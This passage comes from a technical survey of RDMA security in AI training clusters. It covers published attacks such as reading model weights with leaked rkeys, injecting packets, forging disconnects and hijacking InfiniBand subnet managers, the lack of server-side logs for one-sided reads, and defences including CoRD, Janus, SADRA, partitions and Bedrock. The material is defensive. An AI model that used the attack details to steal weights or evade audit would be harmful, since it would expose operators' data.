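| Use a leaked rkey | On a machine with a connection in the right protection domain | Ordinary user | No |
| Inject packets from the victim's machine | On the same physical RNIC | Ordinary user | No |
| Inject packets from another machine | Anywhere that can reach the target | Root | Yes |
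| Forge congestion warnings | Anywhere that can reach the target | Root | Yes |
| Forge a request to disconnect | Anywhere that can reach the target | Ordinary user | No |
| Use up the machine's RDMA connections | On the victim's machine | Ordinary user | No |

IPsec does not protect against another user on the victim's machine because its rules apply to pairs of machines rather than individual users. Both users' packets go through the same encrypted channel, and the receiving card still tells connections apart only by destination QP. InfiniBand cannot use IPsec because it does not run on the Internet Protocol.

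The last three attacks interrupt work but do not expose data. Forged congestion warnings slowed a connection from 2,713 MB/s to 0.04 MB/s. A forged disconnect request did not break the RDMA connection on the tested cards, but programs trusted the notification and closed the connection themselves. The keys that should have authenticated these requests came from one random starting value and a counter, so an attacker who found one key could work out others.

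An operator worried mainly about theft can concentrate on the first two rows. To exploit either weakness, an attacker needs a foothold inside the cluster or its network, but not root on the machine that holds the weights.

### Reads that leave no record

An operator who cannot prevent a theft may still be able to detect it if it was logged. Linux's audit system can log system calls, and SELinux logs the operations it denies. With enough logging turned on, an administrator can work out which process read data from a file or TCP connection, and when.

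In *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* (2020), Kornfeld Simpson, Szekeres and colleagues identified "unauditable data-accesses" as one of the problems that RDMA introduces. They based this on an analysis of recent research systems and did not implement attacks. Xing and Hsu, who later built Bedrock, a defence for RDMA in network switches, also write that RDMA cannot produce audit trails for forensics.

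The difficulty is greatest with one-sided reads. Suppose an operator learns that someone copied weights last month from a region of a server's memory open to remote reading. The operator could answer some questions from the server's logs, but not others.

| Question | Weights sent over TCP | Weights fetched by one-sided reads |
|---|---|---|
| Which local process made the data available? | Audit log, if enabled | Audit log of the RDMA device file, if enabled |
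| Which machine connected? | Audit or firewall log | Log of the TCP exchange, if the programs used one |
| When did the data leave? | Times of the system calls | No record on the server |
| Which part of memory did the other machine read? | The program can log each request | No record on the server |
| How much data left? | Audit log or firewall counters | Totals for the network port at best |

Port totals are weak evidence of theft in a training cluster, because machines exchange tensors constantly and a copy of the weights could be a small fraction of a day's traffic. The program on the reading machine could keep its own log, but a thief would control that program.

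A recording of the packets would also show the address, length and rkey of each read, which are in the read's first packet. Few operators could afford to record all traffic at these speeds. Even with a recording, investigators could not tell two users of the same card apart. If one user injected packets into another's connection, the recording would show them as coming from the victim.

Because of this lack of records, an operator cannot use the server's logs after a break-in to rule out that the attacker used a valid rkey to read a memory region. The cautious assumption is that everything the attacker's connections could reach has leaked.

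Programs can avoid the problem by using two-sided transfers for sensitive data. The client then has to send a request, and the server's program can check and log it before sending anything back. This uses processor time on the server, which one-sided reads are designed to avoid.

### Proposed fixes and their adoption

Some fixes need only changes to programs. A server can give each client its own protection domain, or register memory only for the duration of a transfer, as the Linux NVMe-oF driver does. It can also use a type 2 memory window, whose rkey covers part of a region and is valid for only one QP, so another client can't use a copy of it. Each measure adds setup work, and SPDK left its memory registered because it could not register and release memory efficiently.

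For storage, Taranov and colleagues proposed including two authentication codes in each NVMe-oF message, one for the command and one for the data. The receiver would verify both before acting on the message. Taranov and colleagues acknowledge that a program cannot fully protect one-sided operations this way, because the RNIC carries out the operation before the program can check it.

Card makers could randomize QP numbers and rkeys. They could also make cards refuse a second local connection to the same remote QP, but this might slow connection setup, and an attacker could use the refusals to discover which remote QPs other users are connected to. The more thorough fix is to add a four-byte header containing the source QP number to packets. This would change the InfiniBand standard, so cards from different makers would have to support it. The header would stop an ordinary user from impersonating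 another QP, but not someone who can forge whole packets. Preventing such forgery requires cryptographic authentication, which the research protocol sRDMA adds in the card.

There is little evidence that vendors have adopted the proposed fixes. Taranov and colleagues report that some vendors responded to the connection-exhaustion attack by pointing to the RDMA cgroup, an existing Linux feature that few administrators knew about. NVIDIA publishes security guidelines for InfiniBand, but these do not change the packet format or how a card chooses numbers. As of 2026, RoCEv2 packets on ordinary connections have no field for the source QP, so vendors have not adopted the standard-level fix.

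It is less clear whether current cards assign random rkeys and QP numbers. Heer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that rkeys and sequence number checks are insufficient, and *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* warned the same year of undetected theft through leaked rkeys. Both rely on earlier research for these points and include no new measurements of the cards. An operator can check its own hardware by restarting a machine several times, creating a series of QPs and memory regions after each restart, and comparing the rkeys and QP numbers.

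## Enforcing access rules on the host, in software and in programmable network cards

An operator who does not want to rely on rkeys and QP numbers can add checks between programs and the network. Where these checks can run depends on who controls the machine's software. *Harmonic* (Lou, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual ways cloud customers get RDMA.

| What the customer rents | Can the operator check setup? | Can the operator check transfers? |
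|---|---|---|
| A whole physical machine | Hardly | Hardly |
| A container | Yes, in the kernel | No |
| A virtual machine with its own virtual RNIC | No | No |
| A virtual machine with MasQ | Yes, in the hypervisor | No |
| A container that must use a privileged program such as FreeFlow | Yes | Yes, if they start on that machine |

A customer who rents the whole machine controls its kernel and, according to Lou and colleagues, can change the RNIC's firmware. In the third row, the customer's driver sends setup commands directly to the virtual card, so the operator's software never receives them.

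### MasQ and checks in the hypervisor

He, Wang and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *MasQ* that every RDMA connection needs a QP, so an operator who controls the QPs can isolate customers and apply security rules. With MasQ, the driver inside the virtual machine passes each setup command to a second driver in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), and the second driver carries it out on the card. The hypervisor can refuse to connect a QP, but once it has connected one, the customer's programs send requests directly to the card at normal RDMA speed.

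Like SELinux's partition check, MasQ applies its access rules once, and the hardware then runs without further checks. MasQ does not need InfiniBand partitions, and the hypervisor handles the command that names the remote end, a command SELinux has no rule for. But MasQ identifies virtual machines, not the processes or labels inside them. Chen and colleagues object that nothing inspects the packets after the QP is connected, so an attacker who passes the check can still, for example, forge header fields to take over another connection.

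### LITE, CoRD and the return of the kernel

The alternative is to give up kernel bypass. *LITE* (Tsai and Zhang, 2017) adds a layer to the Linux kernel through which programs share RDMA. According to *LITE Kernel RDMA* (2020), a reader's notes on the work, this layer takes over permission checks and address translation from the card and acts only on the machine that starts a transfer.

Published accounts disagree about how much LITE checks. Chen and colleagues group it with MasQ, as a system that approves a QP but does not check how it is used afterward. Planeta, Bierbaum and colleagues write in *CoRD* (2025) that LITE puts the kernel back into the data path. The second account fits LITE's documentation better, since its developers present it as evidence that RDMA can be fast without kernel bypass. Few operators could adopt LITE today, because programs have to use its interface instead of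 verbs and its developers tested it on Linux 3.11, a kernel from 2013.

Planeta and colleagues designed CoRD to avoid the first of these problems. It keeps the verbs interface, so existing programs run unchanged, but a program can no longer write to the RNIC's registers. To post a send, a read or a write, or to check whether one has finished, the program makes an `ioctl` system call, and the kernel's driver passes the request to the card. The kernel still copies no data. The change took about 250 lines in the kernel driver and 20 in the driver that programs load.

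CoRD's overhead depends on the number of requests, not their size. For the 1 GB tensor, CoRD adds one system call to post the write and some more to check for completion, which take negligible time compared with the transfer. Programs that send many small messages slow down more. Planeta and colleagues tested CoRD on eight machines in Oracle's cloud with 100 Gbps cards and two in Microsoft's with 200 Gbps cards. In one application, ordinary RDMA was up to 24% faster. In another case, the kernel used its new control to manage the network better, and the application ran up to 10% faster than before.

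CoRD should let SELinux apply mandatory access control to every RDMA request, though its developers did not test this. SELinux already checks `ioctl` calls on the RDMA device file, and CoRD makes each request through such a call. An administrator could then stop a process's next transfer, on RoCE as well as InfiniBand, by withdrawing the permission. SELinux does not inspect the call's arguments, so distinguishing reads from writes would require a rule inside CoRD, where the kernel receives the operation, length and remote address along with the calling process's identity. The same code could log these details.

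With CoRD, only the kernel of the machine issuing a one-sided read checks it. The kernel of the machine that holds the weights is not involved, so an attacker who boots a kernel without CoRD on one machine can still read from the others. CoRD also conflicts with GPU-initiated communication, because GPU code posts requests by writing to the registers that CoRD closes off.

### FreeFlow and Snap

FreeFlow and Google's Snap move the work into a separate privileged program. A container that uses FreeFlow cannot open the RNIC, so it passes its requests to the FreeFlow program, which carries them out and returns the results. Lou and colleagues point out that this lets the operator control both setup and transfers, but that one-sided operations remain hard to control on the receiving machine.

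In their comparison of defences, Chen and colleagues describe FreeFlow as more limited, regulating only setup. Both descriptions can be correct if FreeFlow receives every request but has rules only for connections. In that case, an operator could add rules for the other requests.

On a 200 Gbps link with traffic modelled on the training of a language model, Chen and colleagues measured 24.6 Gbps with FreeFlow and 197 Gbps with plain RDMA. At those rates, one gigabyte would take about 325 milliseconds with FreeFlow instead of 41. FreeFlow also kept one processor core fully occupied. They did not measure Snap, but they put it in the same class for processor use. Operators of a training cluster would not accept such a slowdown, since their GPUs would spend much of their time waiting for data.

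### The DPU as an enforcement point

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and memory. Every packet between the host and the network passes through it, including packets requested by a program on the GPU. The operator can manage the DPU separately from the host, so the software that checks packets does not have to run on the host. This matters most when customers rent whole machines and control their kernels.

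Chen and colleagues describe NVIDIA's BlueField-3, which combines an ordinary network card, a data-path accelerator and an Arm processor that handles management. The accelerator has 256 small hardware threads, 190 of which users can program. The card has 1 GB of memory for the accelerator and 16 GB for the Arm processor.

*SADRA* (Rasifard, Farahani Khojasteh and colleagues, 2026) names AWS Nitro and BlueField as deployed products that move security functions out of the host's reach. But Chen and colleagues found that three earlier systems that can run access rules on programmable cards, VFP, AccelNet and Sirius, match only addresses, ports and protocol, so their rules, like those in `iptables`, cannot distinguish an RDMA read from a write.

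### Janus and its rules

Chen and colleagues designed Janus to supply the missing rules. An operator writes the rules in a small language on a central controller, which translates them and sends them to the DPUs. Each DPU then checks every RDMA packet its host sends or receives.

| Kind of packet | Fields that a rule can match |
|---|---|
| Any, on RoCEv2 | Both network addresses and both port numbers |
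| Any, on InfiniBand | The equivalent InfiniBand addresses |
| A connection manager message | Type (such as a connect or disconnect request) and both QP numbers |
| A transfer | Destination QP number, operation code, address in the target's memory |

A rule can require an exact value, a set or a range, and can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". It either allows or denies. Janus leaves out the rkey, the length and the sequence number. In Chen and colleagues' view, these concern correct delivery and memory authentication and do not identify a connection. Janus also has no field for the PKey.

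Many AI programs will never trigger the rules for connection messages, because NCCL exchanges QP numbers over TCP and Janus reads them only in the connection manager's messages. For these programs, an operator has to rely on the rules for transfers.

### Allowing reads and blocking writes

Suppose a server at 10.0.1.105 offers a region of memory to a client at 10.0.1.101. The client may read the region but must not change it. Adapted from an example by Chen and colleagues, the operator needs two rules, here called `allow_reads` and `deny_rest`:

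| Field | `allow_reads` | `deny_rest` |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | 10.0.1.101 | Anything from 10.0.1.0 to 10.0.1.255 |
| Destination address | 10.0.1.105 | 10.0.1.105 |
| Destination port | 4791 | 4791 |
| Destination QP number | 200 or 500 | Any |
| Operation | Read | Any |
| Memory address | 0x1000 to 0x2000 | Any |
| Action | Allow | Deny |

In Janus's language, each condition is a short expression such as `match(opcode in {READ})`, and the operator joins conditions with `&`. The narrow rule has to take precedence over the broad one.

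| Request to the server | Result |
|---|---|
| 10.0.1.101 reads address 0x1800 through QP 200 | Allowed |
| 10.0.1.101 writes to 0x1800 through QP 200 | Dropped |
| 10.0.1.101 reads 0x3000 through QP 200 | Dropped, because the address is outside the range |
| 10.0.1.102 reads 0x1800 through QP 200 | Dropped, because the source is wrong |
| 10.0.2.7 reads 0x1800 through QP 200 | Neither rule applies |

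The last row is a reminder that `deny_rest` covers only one group of addresses. The operator needs a broader rule for everyone else.

Only the first packet of a long write carries a memory address, so a rule about addresses can match only that packet. Blocking that packet should be enough to block the write, since the receiving card will not accept the later packets without the first.

To protect weights from theft, an operator would reverse the example and let other machines write gradients into a server's memory but not read from it. This would stop anyone from using a leaked rkey to read the weights, but a hijacked process on the server could still write them to another machine, because those writes look the same as sending gradients. A rule about memory addresses wouldn't help either, because training programs reuse their buffers.

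Operators also have to rewrite any rule that contains a QP number or buffer address each time a job starts, because cards assign new numbers whenever a program creates QPs, and buffers move between runs. If software on the host reports these values, an attacker who controls the host can report false ones.

### How Janus matches a packet

Janus has to make its decision in well under a microsecond, and most of the design serves this purpose.

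1. The card's hardware assigns each connection to one of the accelerator's threads, so that packets stay in order. New connections go to the least busy thread.
2. The thread reads the packet's header and looks for a matching rule in its own small table of recently used rules.
3. If it finds none, it searches the full table in the accelerator's memory and copies the matching rule into the small one.
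4. It drops the packet or lets it continue.

The small table takes up 1 KB, which just fits in the thread's fastest memory. A lookup there takes 12.8 nanoseconds, compared with 69 in the accelerator's main memory and 318 in the Arm processor's. This works because RDMA packets tend to arrive in bursts from the same connection, so a thread looks up the same rule many times in a row.

When an operator changes the rules, the card prepares a second copy of the table and switches all threads to it at once. Without this step, a change of 100 rules would take effect piecemeal, and some forbidden traffic would continue in the meantime. In the test by Chen and colleagues, forbidden traffic fell to zero at once when the card switched tables. Janus comes closer to complete mediation than any check at connection setup, because it checks each packet against the current rules, even on a connection that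 has been open for weeks.

### Three kinds of attacker

Chen and colleagues assume that the DPUs and switches are trustworthy, and consider three positions for an attacker.

| Attacker | Abilities |
|---|---|
| An ordinary user who has a machine to themselves | Can send valid packets only, but as many as they like, for example to create and destroy QPs without pause |
| Root on a separate machine | Can forge any field of a packet, including congestion warnings |
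| An ordinary user on the victim's machine | Can interfere through the resources they share |

The paper presents rules against five known attacks, in 17 to 32 lines each: overloading a card with atomic operations, exhausting connections, forging disconnect requests, injecting packets and accessing memory without authorisation. By the paper's assessment, FreeFlow can stop one of these (exhausting connections) and Bedrock, which puts the rules in network switches, can stop two. The five do not include forged congestion warnings, although the description of the second attacker does.

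The injection rules allow packets with an approved source address, destination QP, operation and memory range, but they cannot specify the sending QP. The third attacker, who shares the victim's card and network address, can therefore use the method of Taranov and colleagues to inject packets that match a rule just as the victim's own do. This conclusion comes from the packet format rather than an experiment, because Chen and colleagues tested rules against the older injection attack from *ReDMArk*.

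### Janus on a 200 Gbps link

Chen and colleagues used two servers with BlueField-3 cards, connected directly by a 200 Gbps cable. They loaded 300,000 synthetic rules and ran two kinds of traffic, one imitating language model training with large packets and the other imitating queries to a key-value store with many small packets.

| | Training traffic (Gbps) | Key-value traffic (Gbps) | 99th-percentile latency, training (µs) |
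|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 197 | 121 | 3.64 |
| Janus | 195 | 102 | 4.33 |
| FreeFlow | 24.6 | 11.81 | 64.93 |
| Bedrock | 198 | 19.2 | 7.06 |

For training traffic, Janus reduced speed by about 1% and added 0.7 microseconds to the slowest 1% of packets, so the claim that it runs at the full speed of the link holds for this case. With small packets, it lost about 16%. Bedrock had higher latency because traffic between two users of one machine has to travel to the switch and back. Chen and colleagues put Janus's latency at up to 63.1% below Bedrock's, but by their figures it is 39% lower, and 63% is how much higher Bedrock's latency is than Janus's.

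The results show that a DPU can check each packet of a training job at 200 Gbps. They don't show how the design would behave with thousands of machines whose rules change constantly, or on the faster links of newer AI servers. The accelerator had little spare capacity, since its threads were over 97% busy during the training test, though they were almost 94% busy even without rules.

### SADRA and its linked capabilities

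Janus identifies machines and QPs but not processes. SADRA, which Rasifard and colleagues published in September 2026, does identify processes. They designed it for data centres where machines access shared pools of memory or accelerators over the network without going through a kernel. They assume that the attacker controls all software on the host, including the kernel.

SADRA uses capabilities, which are tokens that name a resource and the rights their holder has over it. An rkey is similar, but it works for anyone who presents it over a suitable connection. SADRA ties each token to one process and adds an authentication code that the card computes with a secret key, so host software cannot forge or alter a token.

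The authority to use a piece of memory takes the form of a chain with three links.

| Capability | Where it is | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Process | With the program, as a 256-bit token | The rights of one process |
| Compute | In the card of the machine that runs the process | The rights given to that machine |
| Resource | In the card next to the memory | The definitive record of who may use the region |

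To read remote memory, a process submits the request and its token through a hardware queue. The card on its machine checks the authentication code, the permission and the memory range. It also checks that the request came through the queue belonging to the token's process. It then replaces the process capability with the compute capability and sends the request on. The card next to the memory checks that capability against its own records and confirms which machine the request came from before accessing the memory.

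Rasifard and colleagues argue that neither check is enough alone. The card beside the memory cannot identify which process on a distant machine made the request, so it would have to rely on that machine's software for this information. The card on the process's side can identify the process, but may not have received notice that the permission was withdrawn.

### Revoking access while one end is out of date

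Suppose a training process on machine A owns a region of pooled memory that holds model weights. It lets an evaluation process on machine B read the region and later withdraws the permission.

The withdrawal request goes to the card next to the memory, which places a "fence" on the resource capability it created for B. From then on, that card rejects every request that depends on the capability. B's card may still have an outdated record, in which case it accepts the evaluation process's next read and forwards it to the card next to the memory, which rejects it. That rejection triggers B's card to clear the outdated record. Clearing 128 capabilities took 528 nanoseconds, but the fence already blocks access during that time.

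The design also requires a card to save the fence before confirming it, so that a crash cannot restore the old permission. Like every other scheme, it cannot take back weights that B has already read.

To revoke an rkey in ordinary RDMA, a program normally has to deregister the memory region, which cuts off every client that uses the key. With memory windows, the program can cut off one client at a time, but it has to set up a window for each client in advance.

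### What Rasifard and colleagues proved and measured

The formal model has four properties. A process can get a valid capability only through allocation or legitimate delegation. Delegation never adds rights. A revoked capability stops working even if distant cards have not yet updated. If a process allocates memory in exclusive mode, no other process can get access to it, even with the owner's help.

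Rasifard and colleagues proved these properties for a model of the system and checked the model with SPIN, a program that searches a design's possible states for errors. They leave the full proofs to a separate report. The proofs do not cover the prototype's roughly 20,000 lines of hardware code. The team tested that code with forged tokens, enlarged rights, revoked rights and requests from the wrong customer, and the cards rejected every attempt.

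The prototype runs on FPGAs, chips with reprogrammable circuits, with two compute machines and one memory machine connected by 100 Gbit/s links. With 64 customers at once, it reached 89.5 Gbit/s, practically the same as without the checks. The checks added less than a microsecond to each request on average. They reduced the performance of a recommendation model that fetched its data from remote memory by at most 1.8%.

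These figures cannot be compared with those for Janus, because SADRA's cards exchanged data over TCP/IP, which the FPGA handled itself. In the prototype, the checks added little overhead at about 90 Gbit/s. No one has yet demonstrated them on an RDMA card, where they would need a packet format with room for the capability.

### Comparison with mandatory access control

| | Janus | SADRA |
|---|---|---|
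| Who decides on access? | The operator, centrally | The process that allocated the memory, and those it lets delegate |
| Does the card know the process? | No | Yes, through its hardware queue |
| Does the card know the SELinux label? | No | No |
| Does a change affect open connections? | Yes, at the next packet | Yes, at the next request |
| Must the operator trust the card? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the card see NVLink transfers? | No | No |

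Janus is mandatory in that users cannot change its rules, but it cannot distinguish `trainer_t` from `server_t` when both run on one machine. SADRA can distinguish between the two processes, but its delegation is discretionary, so a training process with permission to delegate can give its read access to any other process, which SELinux policies are meant to prevent. An operator could forbid delegation for sensitive memory, but this would make sharing that memory less flexible.

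Neither design connects to SELinux, but either could. The kernel has the label of the process that creates a QP, so it could report the label and the QP number to the DPU. The controller could then translate a rule about labels into rules about QPs. The DPU would have to rely on the host to report labels correctly, though an attacker would need to compromise the kernel, not just a training process, to send false ones.

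*Harmonic* suggests another source for the same information. Lou and colleagues put a programmable switch between the RNIC and the rest of the machine. Because registered memory is pinned, the switch can use a physical address to identify which customer's memory the card is using. The kernel driver supplies the list of addresses, so this design again requires a trustworthy kernel. Lou and colleagues used it only to stop customers from slowing each other down, on a 25 Gbps card. They wrote in 2024 that a large technology company was building the design into its next RNIC.

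#### An attacker with root on the host

Both designs depend on a card that the host cannot alter. Rasifard and colleagues assume that any firmware or management software able to change the card's records can be trusted, so a flaw in that code would defeat the checks. A BlueField card can also run in modes that give the host's administrator access to its management functions, and an operator must block that access before relying on the card.

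Even a perfectly protected card cannot detect whether a process is acting for its owner. If an attacker with root takes over a training process that holds a valid capability or an approved QP, the card will accept the process's requests. The attacker can also copy weights out of the process's memory and send them through any connection that the rules allow. The card can still restrict which machines the data may go to, and root on the host cannot lift that restriction. SELinux cannot guarantee such a restriction, because root with control of the kernel can switch SELinux off.

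#### Transfers that never reach the card

A DPU checks only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses data that GPUs exchange over NVLink or that processes on the same machine exchange through shared memory.

Rules on a DPU also don't cover traffic that goes through other network cards. Many AI servers have a plain RNIC for each GPU to carry training traffic, and a DPU only for storage and management. Rules on that DPU would not affect the tensors in the training traffic. A server with eight such RNICs would need eight DPUs, or RNICs that can run the rules themselves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the hardware requirement and would prefer the checks to be built into the RNIC.

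## Enforcing access rules in switches and cloud networks

A switch handles the traffic of every machine connected to it, so an operator can enforce rules there even if the servers have plain RNICs. An attacker with root on a server also doesn't directly control the switch. InfiniBand switches enforce one simple kind of rule, the partition. On Ethernet, researchers have built finer rules into programmable switches, and cloud providers apply their own firewalls to RDMA.

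### How InfiniBand enforces partitions

SELinux can restrict which PKey a process uses, but the subnet manager decides which PKeys the process's machine has. NVIDIA's security guidelines for InfiniBand describe how a partition takes effect:

1. An administrator lists the members of each partition in the management software.
2. When a machine joins the network, the subnet manager gives its port a local address and writes the port's PKeys into a table in the RNIC.
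3. If the administrator has turned on partition enforcement in the switches, the subnet manager also configures the switch port next to the machine.
4. A program that sets up a QP chooses a position in the RNIC's table, and the card puts the PKey from that position into every packet.
5. The receiving card, and the switch if enforcement is on, compare the packet's PKey with their own tables and drop the packet if nothing matches.

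Two PKeys match if their lower 15 bits are the same and at least one has the top bit set, which marks full membership.

| Sender's PKey | Receiver's PKey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0x8001 (full) | 0x8001 (full) | Delivered |
| 0x8001 (full) | 0x0001 (limited) | Delivered |
| 0x0001 (limited) | 0x0001 (limited) | Dropped |
| 0x8001 (full) | 0x8002 (full) | Dropped |

Limited membership suits the clients of a shared storage server, because they can reach the server but not each other. It also suits the default partition, which all machines join so that the subnet manager can reach them. In NVIDIA's example, the subnet manager is a full member and all other machines are limited members. With that setting, a training machine and a serving machine could not exchange data over the default partition, even if SELinux let both use unlabelled PKeys.

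The hardware checks every packet against its current table, so an administrator can remove a machine from a partition and stop its traffic without involving that machine's kernel.

Switch enforcement is optional, but it matters if an attacker controls an RNIC's firmware. The attacker could then bypass the card's own PKey table and send packets with any PKey. The receiving card would accept them if the PKey matched one in its table, so the attacker could reach any partition that the target belonged to. A switch port that checks PKeys would drop those packets before they reached the target.

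A partition rule controls only which ports may communicate. If two machines share a partition, the switch treats reads and writes between them the same way.

### Attacks on the subnet manager

The subnet manager configures cards and switches with management packets, which are exempt from the PKey check. An attacker who can send such packets might pose as the subnet manager and change the partitions.

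The main defence is the management key, or M_Key, a number that the subnet manager sets on each RNIC port and each switch. A device drops a configuration packet with the wrong M_Key and can report it. Like the rkey, the M_Key is an access token sent in the packet and is not used for encryption.

Its protection depends on two settings, the first of which is the protection level. At level 0, a port returns its M_Key in response to any request for its port information. At level 1, it answers the same request but returns zero in place of the key. At levels 2 and 3, it refuses every request that lacks the right key.

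The second setting is the lease period, which lets a network recover from a failed subnet manager. When a port receives a wrong key, it notifies the subnet manager and waits. If no reply arrives before the period ends, the key no longer protects the port. An attacker who could keep the subnet manager from answering might then take over the port. A lease period of zero never expires, but the network then cannot recover this way.

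NVIDIA describes further defences against particular attacks:

| Attack | Defence | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with root sends management packets | A firewall in the RNIC's firmware blocks them | Lock the setting so that the customer cannot change it |
| Someone starts a rival subnet manager | A shared SM_Key and a list of permitted managers | Choose a random key and keep the list current |
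| An RNIC reports another card's identity | A file records which card belongs at each switch port | Update the file after every change to the network |

The second attack is possible because subnet managers elect the one with the highest priority as leader, and an attacker can choose a high priority.

In the third attack, the card reports a false GUID, the 64-bit identifier the subnet manager uses to recognise a card and assign its partitions. If two cards report the same GUID, the subnet manager detects the duplicate and isolates them, which can cut off the genuine machine. If the genuine machine is switched off, the subnet manager has no duplicate to detect, so the impostor would presumably receive the genuine machine's partitions. The topology file prevents this because the impostor is connected to the wrong switch port.

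None of these defences helps if an attacker controls the legitimate subnet manager. The attacker could then add a machine to any partition. SELinux on the other members would not prevent this, because their own PKeys would keep the same values and labels. The attacker would still need a working QP and an rkey to read memory. But because the subnet manager also sets the routes through the network, the attacker could route unencrypted traffic through a compromised switch and copy the rkeys there.

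The subnet manager gives each machine a different M_Key, so one stolen key does less damage than a stolen shared key would. However, the database that holds all the keys is as sensitive as the subnet manager. NVLink partitions similarly depend on their control software.

### Bedrock's source checks

RoCE networks have no subnet manager, and their switches normally forward RDMA packets like any other Ethernet traffic. In 2022, Xing, Hsu and colleagues showed in *Bedrock* that a switch could check these packets. They used a switch whose packet processing an operator can program in the P4 language, and intended their design for the switch at the top of each server rack. They assumed that the network and server infrastructure were trustworthy and that only clients might attack.

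Bedrock first checks a packet's source address against the address the switch has stored for the port where the packet arrived. If an attacker forges another machine's address, the two don't match and the switch drops the packet. If the attacker uses its own address, the receiving RNIC rejects the packet because the address doesn't match the connection.

This cannot separate two users of the same machine, whose packets share an address and a switch port. RDMA packets also omit the sending QP's number, which is why one user can inject packets into another's connection. Bedrock works around this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel:

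1. When a process creates a QP, an eBPF program on the client records the QP number and the process ID.
2. When the process connects the QP, the eBPF program checks that the process owns it. It then replaces the server's QP number in the request with the client's own.
3. The client's RNIC therefore puts the client's QP number into every packet, in the field meant for the destination.
4. The switch looks up this number, replaces it with the correct server QP number and forwards the packet.

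An attacker's QP can then reach only the server QP assigned to it, whichever QP number the attacker requested. The method uses the kernel's control over setup to give the switch information it can check on every packet.

The method has two drawbacks. The switch could not recompute the ICRC checksum after changing the QP number, so Xing and colleagues turned ICRC off and relied on Ethernet's checksum. The method also depends on the client's kernel. An attacker with root could remove the eBPF program, and the switch could then identify only the machine that had sent a packet.

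### Access rules and switch memory

In Bedrock, the operator puts QPs into groups and gives each group permission to read or write particular ranges of memory addresses. As with Janus on a DPU, a client can be allowed to read a region but not write to it.

Switches have little of the memory needed for matching ranges, called TCAM. On the switch that Xing and colleagues used, one range match covers at most 20 bits, but a memory address has 48. A simple solution splits the address into three 16-bit parts. The range from `0000 FF00 0000` to `00FF 00FF FFFF` then needs three rules:

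| First part | Second part | Third part |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | FF00 to FFFF | Any |
| 0001 to 00FE | Any | Any |
| 00FF | 0000 to 00FF | Any |

The switch must check both the first and last address of a request, which further increases the number of entries. Bedrock reduces this number by checking the two addresses in separate tables and, if the operator allows it, ignoring the last 12 bits so that rules cover whole 4 KB pages. It also moves the parts that many addresses share into SRAM, which is more plentiful. With these steps, the switch could hold 1.26, 2.98 and 6.95 times as many rules on three workloads based on real traces.

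The tested configurations held at most 30,000 rules, a tenth of the number that Janus held on one DPU. A switch serves a whole rack, so the machines in the rack would have to share that capacity.

### A record of one-sided reads

Bedrock can also supply the log that RDMA servers lack. The switch copies the details of each request, such as the QP, operation and memory address, but not the data. It sends these details to a logging server, combining eight entries into each packet. A single request to read 1 GB of weights needs only one log entry. In the tests, the logging server used less than 90% of one processor core to receive the entries.

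With such a log, an investigator could find out when a client read a server's memory and which addresses it requested. If the operator also uses Bedrock's source checks, the investigator could tell apart two users of the same card. But the log does not stop an attacker from reading memory through a connection that the rules allow, because Bedrock records the read and still forwards it.

The switch can also act on traffic patterns, for example by blocking a network address that has tried too many different rkeys. It has too little memory to store every attempt, so it keeps approximate counts in compact data structures.

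### Bedrock's test results

Xing and colleagues ran nine attacks on machines with 25 Gbps RNICs. Bedrock blocked the forged packets and the forbidden memory accesses, and logged the data theft. In one attack, a client used up more than 20,000 QPs within 80 seconds, which Bedrock stopped by limiting each user to 1,000. In another, the attacker used delays in the RNIC to infer which memory a victim was reading, with about 97% accuracy. After log analysis identified the attack, the switch blocked the attacker's requests.

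| Measurement | Effect of Bedrock |
|---|---|
| Time to set up a QP | From 7.04 to 7.11 ms |
| Time to complete a request, standard benchmark | 3.2% longer on average |
| Requests per second, standard benchmark | 1.0% fewer on average |
| Time to complete a request, workloads from real traces | 2.94% longer on average |
| Requests per second, workloads from real traces | 0.09% fewer on average |

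The low overhead may not hold for small messages on faster networks, since Bedrock lost most of its speed on such traffic in the later comparison with Janus.

Bedrock's source checks, access rules, monitoring and logging also share limited space on the switch. The paper's figures for the four functions add up to about 90% of the TCAM and 96% of the units that update stored counts. These totals assume the largest possible set of access rules, but they suggest that an operator who wanted all four functions would have little room for anything else.

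### Traffic that never reaches the switch

Xing and colleagues consider an attacker and a victim who share a machine but are both clients of a server on another machine, so their packets cross the switch. If the server's memory is on the same machine too, the RNIC can deliver the data internally, and the switch cannot check or log it. The paper does not discuss this case, but it follows from placing the checks in the switch. NVLink transfers also never reach the Ethernet switch.

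An operator could close the first gap by making the RNIC send local traffic out to the switch and back, but this would increase latency and would not help with NVLink.

### The end of Tofino

Bedrock ran on Intel's Tofino switch chip. Xing and colleagues cited Alibaba's large-scale use of Tofino as evidence that operators could deploy Bedrock. In August 2024, however, Intel (2024) announced that it was discontinuing Tofino and Tofino 2. It took the last orders on 30 October 2024 and set 28 February 2025 as the final shipping date.

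According to a later reply in the forum thread *Intel(r) Tofino(tm) Family, TNA, and P4Studio questions* (2022), buyers can still find some used chips. Intel has published much of the software, enough to write a P4 program and run it in a simulator, but not everything a real board needs. Intel planned to stop giving out the remaining drivers after 1 January 2026.

Operators therefore cannot build a new cluster around Bedrock as tested. P4 is not tied to one manufacturer, and Xing and colleagues name NVIDIA's Spectrum switches as another possible target, but someone would have to adapt the program to that hardware and retest it.

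Bedrock also blocked the same attacks when run on a programmable network card from Netronome, but throughput fell by up to 53%, compared with at most 3.2% on the switch. The card also cost about five times as much per unit of bandwidth. Newer cards are faster, as the Janus results show, but one card can't protect a whole rack as a switch can.

### P4Control and labels that follow data

Bedrock identifies QPs and processes but has no equivalent of an SELinux label. *P4CONTROL* (Bajaber, Ji and Gao, 2024) puts labels into network packets and has the switch enforce rules about them. Of the designs covered here, it comes closest to SELinux-style labels enforced by the network.

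A P4Control label is a set of tags, such as `Sales` or `Secret`. Processes, files and packets can all have labels, and the labels spread with the data. When a process reads a file, it takes on the file's tags. It passes its tags to any new file it writes and any process it starts. A copy of a weights file therefore keeps the original's tags, even though it can lose the original's SELinux label.

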